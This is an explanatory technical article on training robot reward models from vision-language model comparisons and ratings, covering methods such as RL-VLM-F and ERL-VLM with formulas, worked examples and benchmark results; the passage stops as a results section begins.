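# Training robot reward models on labels from vision-language models, and what those reward models cost

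## Why robot learning needs a reward, and where vision-language models come in

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that gets higher rewards. In robotics, the reward is often hard to define. A person watching a robot arm pull at a drawer can tell whether it is making progress, but expressing that judgement as a formula takes skilled work, and the next task needs a different formula. Researchers have therefore tried to get the judgement from vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input. In one family of methods, a large VLM receives images of the robot's behaviour and either picks the better of two segments or grades a single one. A second, usually much smaller network, the reward model, then learns to predict rewards that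 agree with those judgements.

### One drawer, two kinds of reward

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, built a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for one robot arm, and opening a drawer is among them. At every time step the simulator supplies a state: 39 numbers that include the position of the gripper, how far open it is, and the positions of the drawer handle and the goal. An action is four numbers, three to move the gripper through space and one to set the force in its fingers. The policy is the learned function that picks the next action from the state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less:

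return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 when it is open and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward matches the designer's intention exactly, but it is very hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random, so every attempt gets zero until the gripper happens to hook the handle and pull. An attempt that almost reached the handle gets the same reward as one that went nowhere near it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tested success-only rewards on several simulated tasks, with five runs per task. Runs that reached the goal by luck soon converged on the best policy. In many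 others, the arm never reached the goal and the return stayed at zero throughout training.

A dense reward pays for partial progress at every step. Meta-World's formula for the drawer has two terms:

reward = 5 × (closeness of the handle to its target + closeness of the gripper to the handle)

Each closeness equals 1 inside a small tolerance and falls towards 0 with distance, so a perfect step scores 10. This reward guides the arm from the first second, but it also gives at least 5 points a step, half the maximum, to a gripper that rests on the handle of a shut drawer. A policy need not settle there, since pulling scores more, but it can collect reward intended as a hint without opening the drawer. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) report a clearer case of exploitation in *PEBBLE*, where a simulated two-legged walker, trained on its benchmark's hand-written reward, reached the maximum score while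 walking on one leg.

Such formulas also take a lot of work to write. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the benchmark's first rewards were all adapted from one, written for a six-step routine of picking up an object and carrying it over a wall. The developers trimmed it for other tasks, but for some of them, training on the trimmed version never produced a high success rate. The developers then wrote about 50 new functions, adding terms where a standard learning algorithm fell short. Training on these produced roughly 90% success after 20 million steps on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. The tasks were in a simulator, which supplies the position of the handle directly. On real robots, as Lee and colleagues note, researchers have resorted to accelerometers to detect a door opening and thermal cameras to detect pouring.

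### Learning the reward from human comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the reward formula with people's choices. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of behaviour, called segments, and picked the better one in each pair. Each choice is called a preference label. A neural network learned to output rewards that made the contractors' choices likely under the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability of preference. The policy then trained on the network's rewards.

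With 700 human labels per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Atari games needed 5,500 labels and gave less consistent results. Contractors spent three to five seconds on each label, so the experiments took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula, using 900 labels given in under an hour.

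Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In the robot tasks, fitting the reward network to comparisons also worked much better than fitting it to exact reward totals, probably because the totals vary so much in size.

The team had to keep collecting labels throughout training, though. When they collected them only at the start, the policy drifted, as it improved, into situations the reward model had not been trained on. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which produced endless rallies. So a labeller has to be available the whole time the robot is learning, and people are not good at that. On one robot task the learning curve was irregular because a contractor had strayed from the usual labelling schedule.

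Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE to get more out of each label. The 2017 method used learning algorithms that discard experience once the policy has changed. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which can reuse old experience stored in a replay buffer. SAC trains one network to predict the return of an action and another to choose actions with high predicted return, with a bonus for varying its actions. The stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE relabels the buffer, recomputing every reward in it after each update of the reward model. Training also begins with an exploration phase that rewards the robot only for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first pairs of clips contain behaviour worth comparing.

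This worked well on locomotion, where 1,400 labels were enough to match SAC trained on the true reward. Manipulation needed far more, with budgets from 2,500 labels for the easier Meta-World tasks up to 25,000 and 50,000 for the two hardest, sweeping an object into a hole and opening a drawer. A program rather than a person gave those labels, instantly and without error, by reading the true reward.

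In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) put the number of labels PEBBLE needs for drawer opening at 25,000, which they called impractical. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, one person would need 21 to 35 hours to provide them. Hejna and Sadigh first trained the reward model on ten other tasks, which cut the number of labels twentyfold. A twentieth of 25,000 is still 1,250 labels, which would take one person an hour or more. That is manageable for one task, but it adds up for a robot that should learn hundreds. The method also requires data from related tasks.

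### What a pretrained model can supply

Large models trained on text and images from many sources can remove the need for a human labeller. Researchers have used them in quite different ways, which have different requirements.

The most direct is to treat the similarity between an image and a sentence as the reward. CLIP, the usual choice, consists of an image network and a text network, trained together so that a picture and its caption land close to each other in a shared space of vectors. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, took the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

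reward = (text vector · image vector) / (length of text vector × length of image vector)

This method needs one sentence per task, but no labels or reward model. A simulated humanoid learned poses such as kneeling, doing the splits and sitting in a lotus position from sentences like "a humanoid robot kneeling". Five of eight poses reached 100% success, as judged by one of the researchers, but the robot never succeeded at standing on one leg or at crossing its arms. The humanoid tasks worked only with the largest public CLIP model. In a simpler test, driving a car up a hill, the policy learned nothing useful until the researchers added realistic textures to the scene. RoboCLIP, a related method, compares a video of the robot's whole attempt with a demonstration video or a written description.

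This approach suits poses because a single picture shows the difference between kneeling and standing. Opening a drawer two centimetres further makes a much smaller difference to the image, so the similarity score may barely change.

In a second line of work, researchers prompt a language model to write the reward function as code. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, name Eureka, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards as examples. The code resembles Meta-World's drawer formula but doesn't take months of human effort to write. However, it needs variables such as the exact position of the handle, and usually access to the simulator's source code. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, give folding a cloth as a case where this fails, because the program would have to track many points on the fabric, and different points for each kind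 of fold. Testing a candidate function also typically takes several complete training runs, as Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*.

The remaining option keeps the 2017 method but replaces the contractors with a large VLM, which labels the behaviour from images and a description of the task. Wang and colleagues did this with pairs of single images. The approach needs images in which progress is visible, but no simulator code or exact positions. If the VLM's labels are wrong, a reward model trained on them will reward the wrong thing.

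Direct comparisons give mixed evidence that this option is better than plain similarity. Luu and colleagues compared the approaches in offline learning, where the policy trains only on a fixed dataset. For the similarity rewards, they used implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm that avoids estimating the value of actions absent from the dataset.

| Source of the reward | Drawer opening, % success | Average of four tasks, % |
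|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 63.0 | 59.5 |
| RoboCLIP similarity | 69.0 | 50.0 |
| Reward model fitted to VLM preferences | 67.4 | 61.7 |
| None (copying the dataset's actions) | 61.5 | 51.9 |

On the drawer task, the three rewards differed by less than the spread between repeated runs, which was 7 to 12 points. About half the episodes in the dataset were already successful, which probably left little for any reward to add. Wang and colleagues, whose policies gathered their own experience from scratch, report a large advantage for preference labels. Müller and Kudenko summarise a separate comparison by Klissarov and colleagues (2025), in which reward models learned from AI preferences also did best. Similarity rewards matched the true objectives poorly, and rewards written as code did better but needed a usable symbolic description of the environment. The preference-based models still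 produced noisy rewards that sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

### The training loop and its costs

Why fit a reward model at all, when the VLM could grade every step itself? The reason is volume. In Müller and Kudenko's easier Meta-World tasks, training converged within 200,000 steps, which would mean up to 200,000 calls to a large model for a single simple skill. A small network can learn from a few thousand answers and then supply rewards almost for free. Wang and colleagues arrange the work in a cycle, and most later methods keep its outline:

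1. The robot acts under its current policy. The method stores states, actions and predicted rewards in the replay buffer, and camera images beside them.
2. From the stored images it draws segments to judge. A segment can be one image or a short video. Wang and colleagues pick pairs at random; PEBBLE prefers pairs about which its reward model is unsure.
3. The VLM receives the segments with a description of the goal and returns a label. It may also abstain, answering that it sees no difference or cannot tell.
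4. The reward model trains on all the labels so far.
5. The method relabels the replay buffer with the new reward model.
6. The policy trains on the relabelled experience, in this case with SAC, and the cycle starts again.

Step 3 obviously takes a lot of computation. Each method has a query budget, which limits how many labels it may request, and when the vision-language model abstains, the query uses up part of that budget without giving the reward model anything to learn from. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, consider such labelling impractical because each query takes substantial computation and the model often abstains on visually difficult pairs. Step 2 takes little computation, but a poor choice of segments wastes queries.

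Fitting the reward model seems to take little compute by comparison. PEBBLE's is three copies of a three-layer network, which is tiny by current standards. But relabelling means running the model over the entire buffer after every update, which takes longer as the buffer and the model grow. A learned reward also takes up researchers' time. Luu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is already delicate to tune, and that a learned reward adds more settings to adjust and another source of error, which passes from the reward model to the predicted returns and then to the policy. Step 1 is also slow on a physical robot, because the arm cannot run faster than real time.

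### Where researchers test these methods

Most of the experiments use a few simulated environments. Meta-World, the most common, has a single arm and tabletop objects. SoftGym simulates deformable objects and liquids, and Wang and colleagues used it for folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling. Franka Kitchen places a nine-jointed arm in a kitchen with a microwave, a light switch and stove burners, and whatever is irrelevant to the task acts as visual clutter. In ALFRED, an agent follows written instructions for multi-step household chores, such as heating food and putting it on a table.

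A simulator stores the true position of every object, so researchers can compute the correct answer to any comparison, called a ground-truth label, and count how often the VLM disagrees with it. With a real robot, a person has to watch and decide which answer is correct.

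## Asking a vision-language model which of two behaviours is better

RL-VLM-F (Wang et al., 2024) is the version of the training loop that later researchers usually build on or use as a baseline. For each new task, the user writes one short description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer", and the rest of the prompt stays the same.

### From two images to one label

The policy and the reward model both start out random. The method draws image pairs at random from all stored experience, so one pair might show a shut drawer beside a half-open one, and the next might show two shut drawers.

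The VLM handles each pair in two stages. The analysis prompt contains both images and three questions: what the first image shows, what the second shows, and whether they differ in terms of achieving the goal. The VLM replies in free text. The labelling prompt then repeats the questions together with that reply, and asks for a single number:

- 0 if the first image achieves the goal better
- 1 if the second image does
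- −1 if the text is unsure or there is no difference

The labelling prompt contains no images, so a text-only model could handle it, but Wang and colleagues used the same VLM for simplicity. The method discards every pair labelled −1 and adds the rest to its set of preference labels.

Wang and colleagues also tried skipping the analysis stage, which saves a call, by using a single prompt that contained the same three questions but asked for the number straight away. Policies trained on those labels did worse on three of four tasks. Newer models may not need the analysis. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts on 100 image pairs from each of ten tasks, where guessing would get half the answers right. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 79% both with the two-stage prompt and with one that simply asked which image was better. But for GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model,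 the analysis raised the average from 56% to 68%.

### Fitting rewards to the labels

The reward model takes an image and outputs a number. The Bradley-Terry model turns the rewards of two segments into the probability that segment 1 is better than segment 0:

P(1 beats 0) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁))

R₀ and R₁ are the sums of the rewards of all the images in each segment. In RL-VLM-F a segment is a single image, so each sum has only one term, and the formula simplifies to

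P(1 beats 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₀)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability rises as r₁ pulls ahead of r₀. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

loss for one pair = −ln P(1 beats 0) if the label is 1, or −ln P(0 beats 1) if the label is 0

The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the VLM's answer.

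Suppose the reward model gives 0.8 to a half-open drawer and 0.2 to a shut one. The difference is 0.6, so the probability that the half-open drawer is better is about 0.646. The loss is −ln 0.646, or about 0.44, if the VLM picked the half-open drawer, and −ln 0.354, or about 1.04, if it picked the shut one.

The slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference is 0.35 for the label that agrees with the model and 0.65 for the label that contradicts it, so a contradicting label has almost twice the effect on a training step, whether or not it is correct. Over many similar pairs, these opposing effects balance out, which is how either-or answers can produce graded rewards. If the VLM prefers the half-open drawer three times out of four, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1.

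RL-VLM-F also limits how far apart two rewards can get. The network's last operation is tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The rewards of two images can therefore differ by at most 2, so the probability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88, and the loss on any label stays above 0.12. Without this limit, training on labels that never contradicted each other would keep pushing the rewards apart. The cap is higher for longer segments because their rewards add up, and with two images per segment the probability can reach 0.98.

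The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. According to a survey by Liang and colleagues, the values are meaningful only for ranking items like those compared in training. A reward of 0.8, for example, doesn't mean that the drawer is 80% open. The values can also shift during training. Chen and colleagues ran a reward model of this kind on the same expert demonstration at two points in training, after 512,000 and 942,000 steps, and found that the rewards for identical images had changed substantially.

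That is why relabelling matters: it puts old and new experience on the same scale before SAC updates the policy.

In these experiments, the reward model takes images as input, while the policy takes the simulator's numerical state, which in Meta-World includes object positions. RL-VLM-F can therefore compute the reward without exact positions, but a real robot running the same policy would still need them.

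### Results on seven simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks. The easiest was balancing a pole on a moving cart. Three came from Meta-World: opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. The other three were the SoftGym tasks with the cloth, the rope and the glass of water. They ran every method with five random seeds and the same SAC settings, so that only the reward differed.

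RL-VLM-F did better than four competing rewards on every task. Two were similarity rewards from the pretrained image-text models CLIP and BLIP-2, and these solved only the pole task. The third was RoboCLIP with a written description, which the team ran only on the Meta-World tasks. The fourth, VLM Score, used the VLM to score each image from 0 to 1.

The team also trained reward models on ground-truth labels, computed from each benchmark's own reward function. RL-VLM-F matched or beat these models on six of the seven tasks, all except folding the cloth. It did better on the sweeping task, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark rewards the robot for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it into a hole. The VLM's instruction mentioned only the distance between the cube and the hole.

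These results came with a good deal of help for the VLM:

- In the Meta-World images, the team made the robot transparent, so that the VLM could concentrate on the object. They suggest that image-editing software could remove a real robot from its camera images.
- They moved the Meta-World cameras to put the object near the centre of the picture.
- They started the gripper close to the object, which also shortens the part of the task where nothing visible happens to the object.
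- They used Gemini-Pro for six tasks, but it did poorly on the cloth, so they switched to OpenAI's GPT-4V for that task. Usage limits kept them from running GPT-4V on the others.

If the robot is invisible in the images, a shut drawer looks the same wherever the gripper is, so the labels cannot reward the robot for approaching the handle. The hand-written drawer reward includes hints for this early part of the task. Starting the gripper near the handle makes such hints less necessary, so the experiments provide little evidence about tasks in which the robot first has to find and reach the object.

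Chen and colleagues reran RL-VLM-F with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer model than Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, and kept the camera and gripper adjustments. It reached 100% success on the pole, rope, water, football, sweeping and drawer tasks. This figure is generous because it uses the best checkpoint from each of three runs. By the same measure, CLIP similarity also reached 100% on the rope and football tasks, but only 33% on the drawer task, and it failed completely on the water task.

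Chen and colleagues also tried four tasks in Minecraft, where the agent sees the world in first person and has to find its way to an animal or fight one. Agents trained with RL-VLM-F succeeded in 29% to 53% of attempts. Agents trained on a hand-written dense reward were much better at fighting a spider (99% against 53%) but worse at milking a cow (38% against 50%). The results varied widely between runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

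### Why comparisons worked better than scores

VLM Score is the most informative of the baselines because it differs from RL-VLM-F mainly in the question it asks the VLM. Both methods use the same VLM, the same number of queries and the same reward model design. In VLM Score, the VLM first describes a single image and then scores it, with 1 meaning that the robot has achieved the goal. The reward model learns to predict these scores.

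On the drawer task, this reward model gave a reward of zero at every step of an expert demonstration, even as the drawer opened. Wang and colleagues think that most of the VLM's scores during training were zero, so the reward model could keep its error low by always predicting zero. That is plausible, since an untrained robot produces many images of shut drawers. The prompt also defined only one score, 1 for success, so a VLM may reasonably give zero to a drawer that is open by a few centimetres. If the VLM instead compares that drawer with a shut one, it can pick the better one without scoring either.

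Along the expert demonstrations, the comparison-based reward was noisy and had many local dips. On the drawer and football tasks it was still highest when the robot had made the most progress, but on the sweeping task it was not. The policies learned anyway, presumably because SAC maximises a sum of rewards over many steps, which smooths out some of the noise.

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), by Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, is the broader comparison that Müller and Kudenko summarise. Its results point the same way, though those for robots are harder to interpret. The paper, a poster at the ICLR conference in 2025, compares four kinds of reward: preferences between two observations, scores from 0 to 5, reward code and embedding similarity. The team tested them in four settings, with ten seeds each. Three settings were text-based: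 a set of web-browsing tasks, the word game Wordle and the dungeon game NetHack. The fourth was the same three Meta-World tasks that Wang and colleagues used, with camera images as input.

Preferences were the only source that produced useful rewards in all four settings. Scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but fell far behind in NetHack. Code could compete in Meta-World, but only with extra help, as these average success rates show:

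| Source of the Meta-World reward | Success, % |
|---|---|
| Preferences from PaliGemma, using images | 72 |
| Code from GPT-4o, using images | 0 |
| The same, with an expert demonstration | 79 |
| Code from GPT-4o, using numerical state | 5 |
| The same, with background knowledge of the environment | 76 |

PaliGemma's 72% is impressive for an open VLM with three billion parameters that is much less capable in general than GPT-4o, but it is not clear what the figure includes. Klissarov and colleagues also report that PaliGemma's preferences led to only 15% success on the sweeping task. If 72% were the average over the three tasks, the other two would have to average slightly more than 100%, which is impossible. The figure probably dates from after the team fine-tuned PaliGemma on images of the sweeping task with captions written by GPT-4o. About 100 captioned images were enough for a large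 improvement.

The Meta-World prompt was also unusual. It showed the two images one at a time and asked whether each satisfied the task, rather than which was better. The scores went directly to the learning algorithm, with no reward model in between, so the advantage over scores in Meta-World may come partly from fitting a reward model. Wang and colleagues fitted a reward model for both comparisons and scores, which makes theirs the cleaner test of one against the other.

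Chen and colleagues found evidence that fitting a reward model to a VLM's labels is itself helpful. They used Phi-3.5, a small open VLM, to judge progress between an earlier and a later image. They compared using its answer at every time step as the reward with using the output of a small network trained on its labels. The trained network led to better policies, and they attribute this to the network averaging out noise in the VLM's answers.

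Klissarov and colleagues also treat abstentions differently from RL-VLM-F. They keep a pair when the model has no preference, and count it as half a vote for each side:

loss for a tie = −½ ln P(1 beats 0) − ½ ln P(0 beats 1)

This loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, so training on a tie moves them closer together. That uses a query RL-VLM-F would waste, but it is only right if "no preference" means that the two situations are equally good. If the VLM cannot detect the difference between them, training on the tie makes the reward model ignore a difference that may matter.

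The resulting reward measures something closer to progress than to success. In a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, Klissarov and colleagues found that the learned reward identified the key and the door as important steps. An agent trained on it succeeded reliably in a fraction of the time needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal.

### Learning to dress an arm from recorded data

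RL-VLM-F needs a robot that can practise for hundreds of thousands of steps, which is hard to arrange outside a simulator and risky when the task involves a person. Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted it to offline learning in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*. Their method draws random image pairs from an existing dataset, labels them using RL-VLM-F's two-stage prompt, trains the reward model until it converges, and then assigns a reward to every recorded step. IQL learns a policy from the dataset with these rewards. The dataset never changes, so there is no cycle of acting, labelling and relabelling.

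The team first tested this in simulation, with datasets of different quality. One contained random actions, one came from a partly trained policy and one from an expert policy. Three runs per method gave these success rates on the drawer task:

| Method | Random data, % | Medium data, % | Expert data, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, ground-truth reward | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| IQL, reward from VLM preferences | 91 | 85 | 99 |
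| IQL, the same reward for every step | 19 | 84 | 100 |
| CLIP similarity reward | 0 | 24 | 99 |
| Copying the recorded actions | 4 | 88 | 100 |

The VLM's labels helped enormously with random data. With medium data, they did no better than a constant reward, which contains no information about the task, and copying the actions worked just as well. This fits the offline comparison by Luu and colleagues, where the different rewards also performed similarly. A learned reward is most useful when the data contain good moments that the policy has to pick out from bad ones. Venkataraman and colleagues reused labels from the original RL-VLM-F experiments instead of collecting new ones from each dataset, which made the simulated test easier in one respect than it looks.

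They then used a real robot, which had to pull one sleeve of a garment up a person's arm to the shoulder. The recorded data came from an earlier study with human participants and consisted of 485 attempts, including failures, with 26,158 steps in total. GPT-4o compared 4,000 random pairs of images.

Cloth has no short numerical description that a camera can reliably measure, so both the reward model and the policy used point clouds, sets of 3D points recorded by a depth camera. The VLM still received ordinary photographs. Each label compares two moments in the recording, so the reward model can use any other sensor data from those moments as input.

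For safety and consistency, the team tested the policy on a manikin and on a second robot's arm instead of a person. They compared it with 3D Diffusion Policy, which learns to copy the recorded actions. Each policy made five attempts with each of three garments on each arm, and an attempt ended after 60 steps or when the force exceeded 7 newtons. On the manikin, both policies pulled the sleeve over about 90% of the arm on average. On the robot arm, whose shape and pose were less like those of the people in the data, the policy trained on VLM preferences covered 83% and the copying policy covered 32%. The copying policy kept pushing forward instead of following the forearm, and the garment got stuck.

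This is good evidence that the labels were accurate enough to be useful on a real robot. It is weaker evidence for preference labels in particular, because the team didn't try any other reward on the dressing task. Any reasonable reward might have helped the policy avoid copying the failures in the data.

From certain camera angles, GPT-4o missed that the robot was holding the garment and judged that the person was already dressed. It once reported a hanger that wasn't there. It also often misjudged which image was further along early in an attempt, when the cloth had moved very little. Images taken moments apart produced noisy labels, so Venkataraman and colleagues compared only images that were at least a set number of steps apart.

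### From single images to longer segments

All of these robot experiments use single images, so they depend on progress being visible in a still picture, as it is for a drawer or a sleeve. But a still picture doesn't show whether an upright pole is falling, or whether the robot is opening or closing a half-open drawer.

Chen and colleagues built a simple task to show where a single-image reward must fail. An agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. To reward this, each position would have to score higher than the one before it, so after a full lap the starting position would have to score higher than itself. A reward that gives each position a single number cannot do that, however accurate the labels are. Their agent failed to learn the task from such a reward.

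Their solution still shows the VLM pairs of single images, but uses the labels to train a second network that takes two images and predicts which is better. While the policy trains, this network compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. The agent gets a reward of 1 for clear progress, −1 for a clear step back and 0 otherwise. The network makes each comparison in both orders, and the reward is nonzero only if the two predictions agree. An agent trained on this relative reward learned to go around the ring. In the Minecraft tasks, averaging the relative reward with the ordinary single-image reward raised success from 53% to 85% for fighting a spider and from 50% to 95% for milking a cow.

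The other approach is to show the labeller more than one moment. Luu and colleagues have a VLM compare two stretches of a robot's trajectory. Klissarov and colleagues used pairs of observation sequences in NetHack, where a good player has to keep exploring. Earlier work had encouraged exploration with a hand-made term that reduced the reward for observations the agent had already seen often. Because the language model compared whole sequences, the team could instead tell it to avoid repetitive behaviour, and the agent did about as well as it had with the hand-made term. Performance collapsed when the reward depended only on the current observation. It also collapsed when the team collected all the labels before training began, and Christiano and colleagues had similar trouble with early labels in Pong.

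Longer segments, however, make it harder for the reward model to learn how much reward each image should get. The Bradley-Terry formula adds up the rewards within a segment, so one label on two ten-image segments constrains only the two totals. If the drawer opens in the last three images of the better segment, the label doesn't show that those three deserve more credit than the other seven. The model has to learn this from how the labels vary across many segments.

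Complex scenes also make labelling harder for the VLM. Chen and colleagues used only single images because they considered VLMs less reliable with several images or video in such scenes. Müller and Kudenko (2026) also use pairs of single images, and they had to add a task description to the prompt to get more accurate labels in the cluttered Franka Kitchen.

Liang and colleagues list several attempts to give the labeller more information about movement. MVR uses a video-language model to rank behaviour filmed from several viewpoints, and VLP learns to score whole videos against an instruction. VARP adds sketches of the robot's trajectory so that a still picture shows how the robot moved.

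## Asking for a rating of one behaviour or a ranking of several

A VLM can also grade a single segment or rank several, instead of comparing two. Wang and colleagues found that grading with raw scores between 0 and 1 produced a useless reward for the drawer task. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) still uses grading. In its method, ERL-VLM, the VLM picks one of a few named grades, such as bad, average or good, and the reward model learns from those labels.

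### The case against pairs

A comparison provides at most one bit of information, which is which segment is better. It doesn't show how much better, or whether either segment is any good. It also puts two segments in the prompt, which roughly doubles the VLM's input. When two segments are about equally good, VLMs often report a difference that isn't there. RL-VLM-F lets the VLM abstain on such pairs but then discards them, so those queries add nothing to the training data.

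A rating can provide more information than a comparison when most images show the same stage of a task. Suppose that early in training 90% of the stored images show a shut drawer, 8% a slightly open one and 2% an open one. A random pair then shows two different stages only 18% of the time, so the average comparison provides at most 0.18 bits. A rating that sorts these images correctly provides about 0.54 bits, which is three times as much but well below the 1.58 bits it would provide if all three stages were equally common. Better pairs would narrow the gap between comparisons and ratings, and Wu and colleagues choose pairs that the VLM is more likely to be able to tell apart.

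The rating method was first designed for people. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 volunteers trained simulated robots, each spending 30 minutes on ratings and 30 minutes on comparisons. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but fewer than 9 comparisons, and found rating less demanding. On the two tasks with a measurable reward, ratings led to similar or better policies than comparisons did. The volunteers had only two grades to choose from, which is much easier than giving a precise score, so these results may not conflict with the finding by Christiano and colleagues that people compare more consistently than they score.

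### Prompts for a drawer and for a kitchen

ERL-VLM keeps the two-stage questioning of RL-VLM-F. For Meta-World, the VLM first receives one image and the task, and is told to focus on the target object and analyse how far the task is complete. The second prompt contains that analysis and a list of grades to choose from, but doesn't define the grades. In one published example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rated a slightly open drawer "average" because the task was partly complete.

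A single image is often not enough in ALFRED, where the agent walks around a kitchen and sees it in first person. There the VLM receives a sequence of images together with the actions between them, such as "rotate left" or "pick up object". It describes what changed at each step and then grades every step:

- **Bad:** the task is not complete.
- **Average:** the task is partly complete, or the step is critical for reaching the goal, for example because the target object comes into view.
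- **Good:** the task is complete.

When the agent had to fetch a mug from a coffee maker, Gemini rated the first ten steps as bad, the step where the agent looked down at the machine as average, and the pickup as good. In a failed attempt, it rated the approach to the mug as average, then switched to bad when the agent turned away and picked up a bowl instead.

### From grades to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model needs two segments, so ratings require a different formula. ERL-VLM uses the one by White and colleagues. The reward model predicts a reward for each step, and the sum over the segment is its predicted return. The method rescales this to lie between 0 and 1:

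R = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

White and colleagues take the lowest and highest returns over all rated segments, whereas ERL-VLM takes them over the current training batch. The method divides the scale into one range per grade, with boundaries b₀ = 0, b₁, b₂, … up to 1 placed so that each range holds as many segments as the labeller gave that grade. If the VLM rated 70 of 100 segments bad, 20 average and 10 good, b₁ lies between the 70th and 71st lowest predicted returns, and b₂ between the 90th and 91st.

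The probability of grade i is

P(grade i) = exp(−k(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − bⱼ)(R − bⱼ₊₁))

If R lies inside a grade's range, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. For every other grade, the exponent is zero or negative. The grade whose range contains R therefore gets the highest probability.

The constant k represents how noisy the labels are, and a larger k makes the grades more distinct. The formula in the ERL-VLM paper leaves it out, which is equivalent to k = 1. White and colleagues used k = 30 in an illustration with five grades. The difference is large. With three grades, boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and R = 0.5, the probabilities are:

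| Grade | (R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁) | Probability, k = 1 | Probability, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1/12 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Average | −1/36 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Good | 1/12 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

With k = 1, a segment exactly in the middle of the "average" range has only a 0.36 probability of getting the grade "average", barely better than a random guess. Even the segment with the highest return in the batch has only a 0.43 probability of getting "good".

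White and colleagues fit the reward model with the cross-entropy loss, −ln P(the grade the labeller gave). With k = 1, the loss for a segment rated good is 0.84 if the model places it at the top of the scale and 1.51 if it places it at the bottom. With k = 30, the two losses would be almost 0 and about 20. A small k therefore trains the model less strongly to separate the grades, but it also limits the damage from a wrong label, much as the cap on rewards does in RL-VLM-F. Luu and colleagues built on White's code, so their experiments may have used a different k from the one the published formula implies.

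*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) replaces this likelihood with a squared error on ranks, which uses the order of the grades directly. In a study where people rated robot behaviour, its method consistently did better than White's.

### When almost every rating is "bad"

An untrained robot rarely opens a drawer, so most early ratings are "bad". If a training batch contains only "bad" ratings, the reward model cannot learn from it where the boundary between "bad" and better ratings lies. The rescaling makes this worse because it stretches even tiny differences in predicted return between failed attempts over the whole range from 0 to 1. The failed attempt with the highest predicted return therefore gets R = 1, the value a successful attempt would get in another batch. Luu and colleagues found that the reward model ended up predicting the most common rating nearly everywhere.

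Comparisons are less prone to this problem. If the VLM picks the better image from a random pair, it picks the first about half the time, even when few of the images show an open drawer.

ERL-VLM compensates for rare grades in two ways. It fills each training batch with examples of every grade, called stratified sampling, so that each boundary between grades has examples on both sides. Its loss function also gives more weight to rare grades, so that the model can't do well by ignoring them. Removing both made the policies worse, especially on the sweeping and drawer tasks. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with mean absolute error, which is less sensitive to wrong labels, helped even more.

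Neither remedy can supply a rating that the VLM has never given. The robot still has to open the drawer by accident at least once, or start with some good examples. In ALFRED, Luu and colleagues put three human demonstrations of each task in the replay buffer before training.

### How well ratings worked

Luu and colleagues compared ERL-VLM with RL-VLM-F and two similarity rewards, CLIP and RoboCLIP. Both label-based methods used Gemini 1.5 Pro and the same query budget. The budget was 10,000 queries over a million steps on each of three Meta-World tasks. In ALFRED, it was 1,500 queries for 20 tasks in ten kitchens, or about 75 per task. Roughly 1,000 of the ALFRED queries were used on the demonstrations before the agent started practising. Each result is an average over three runs.

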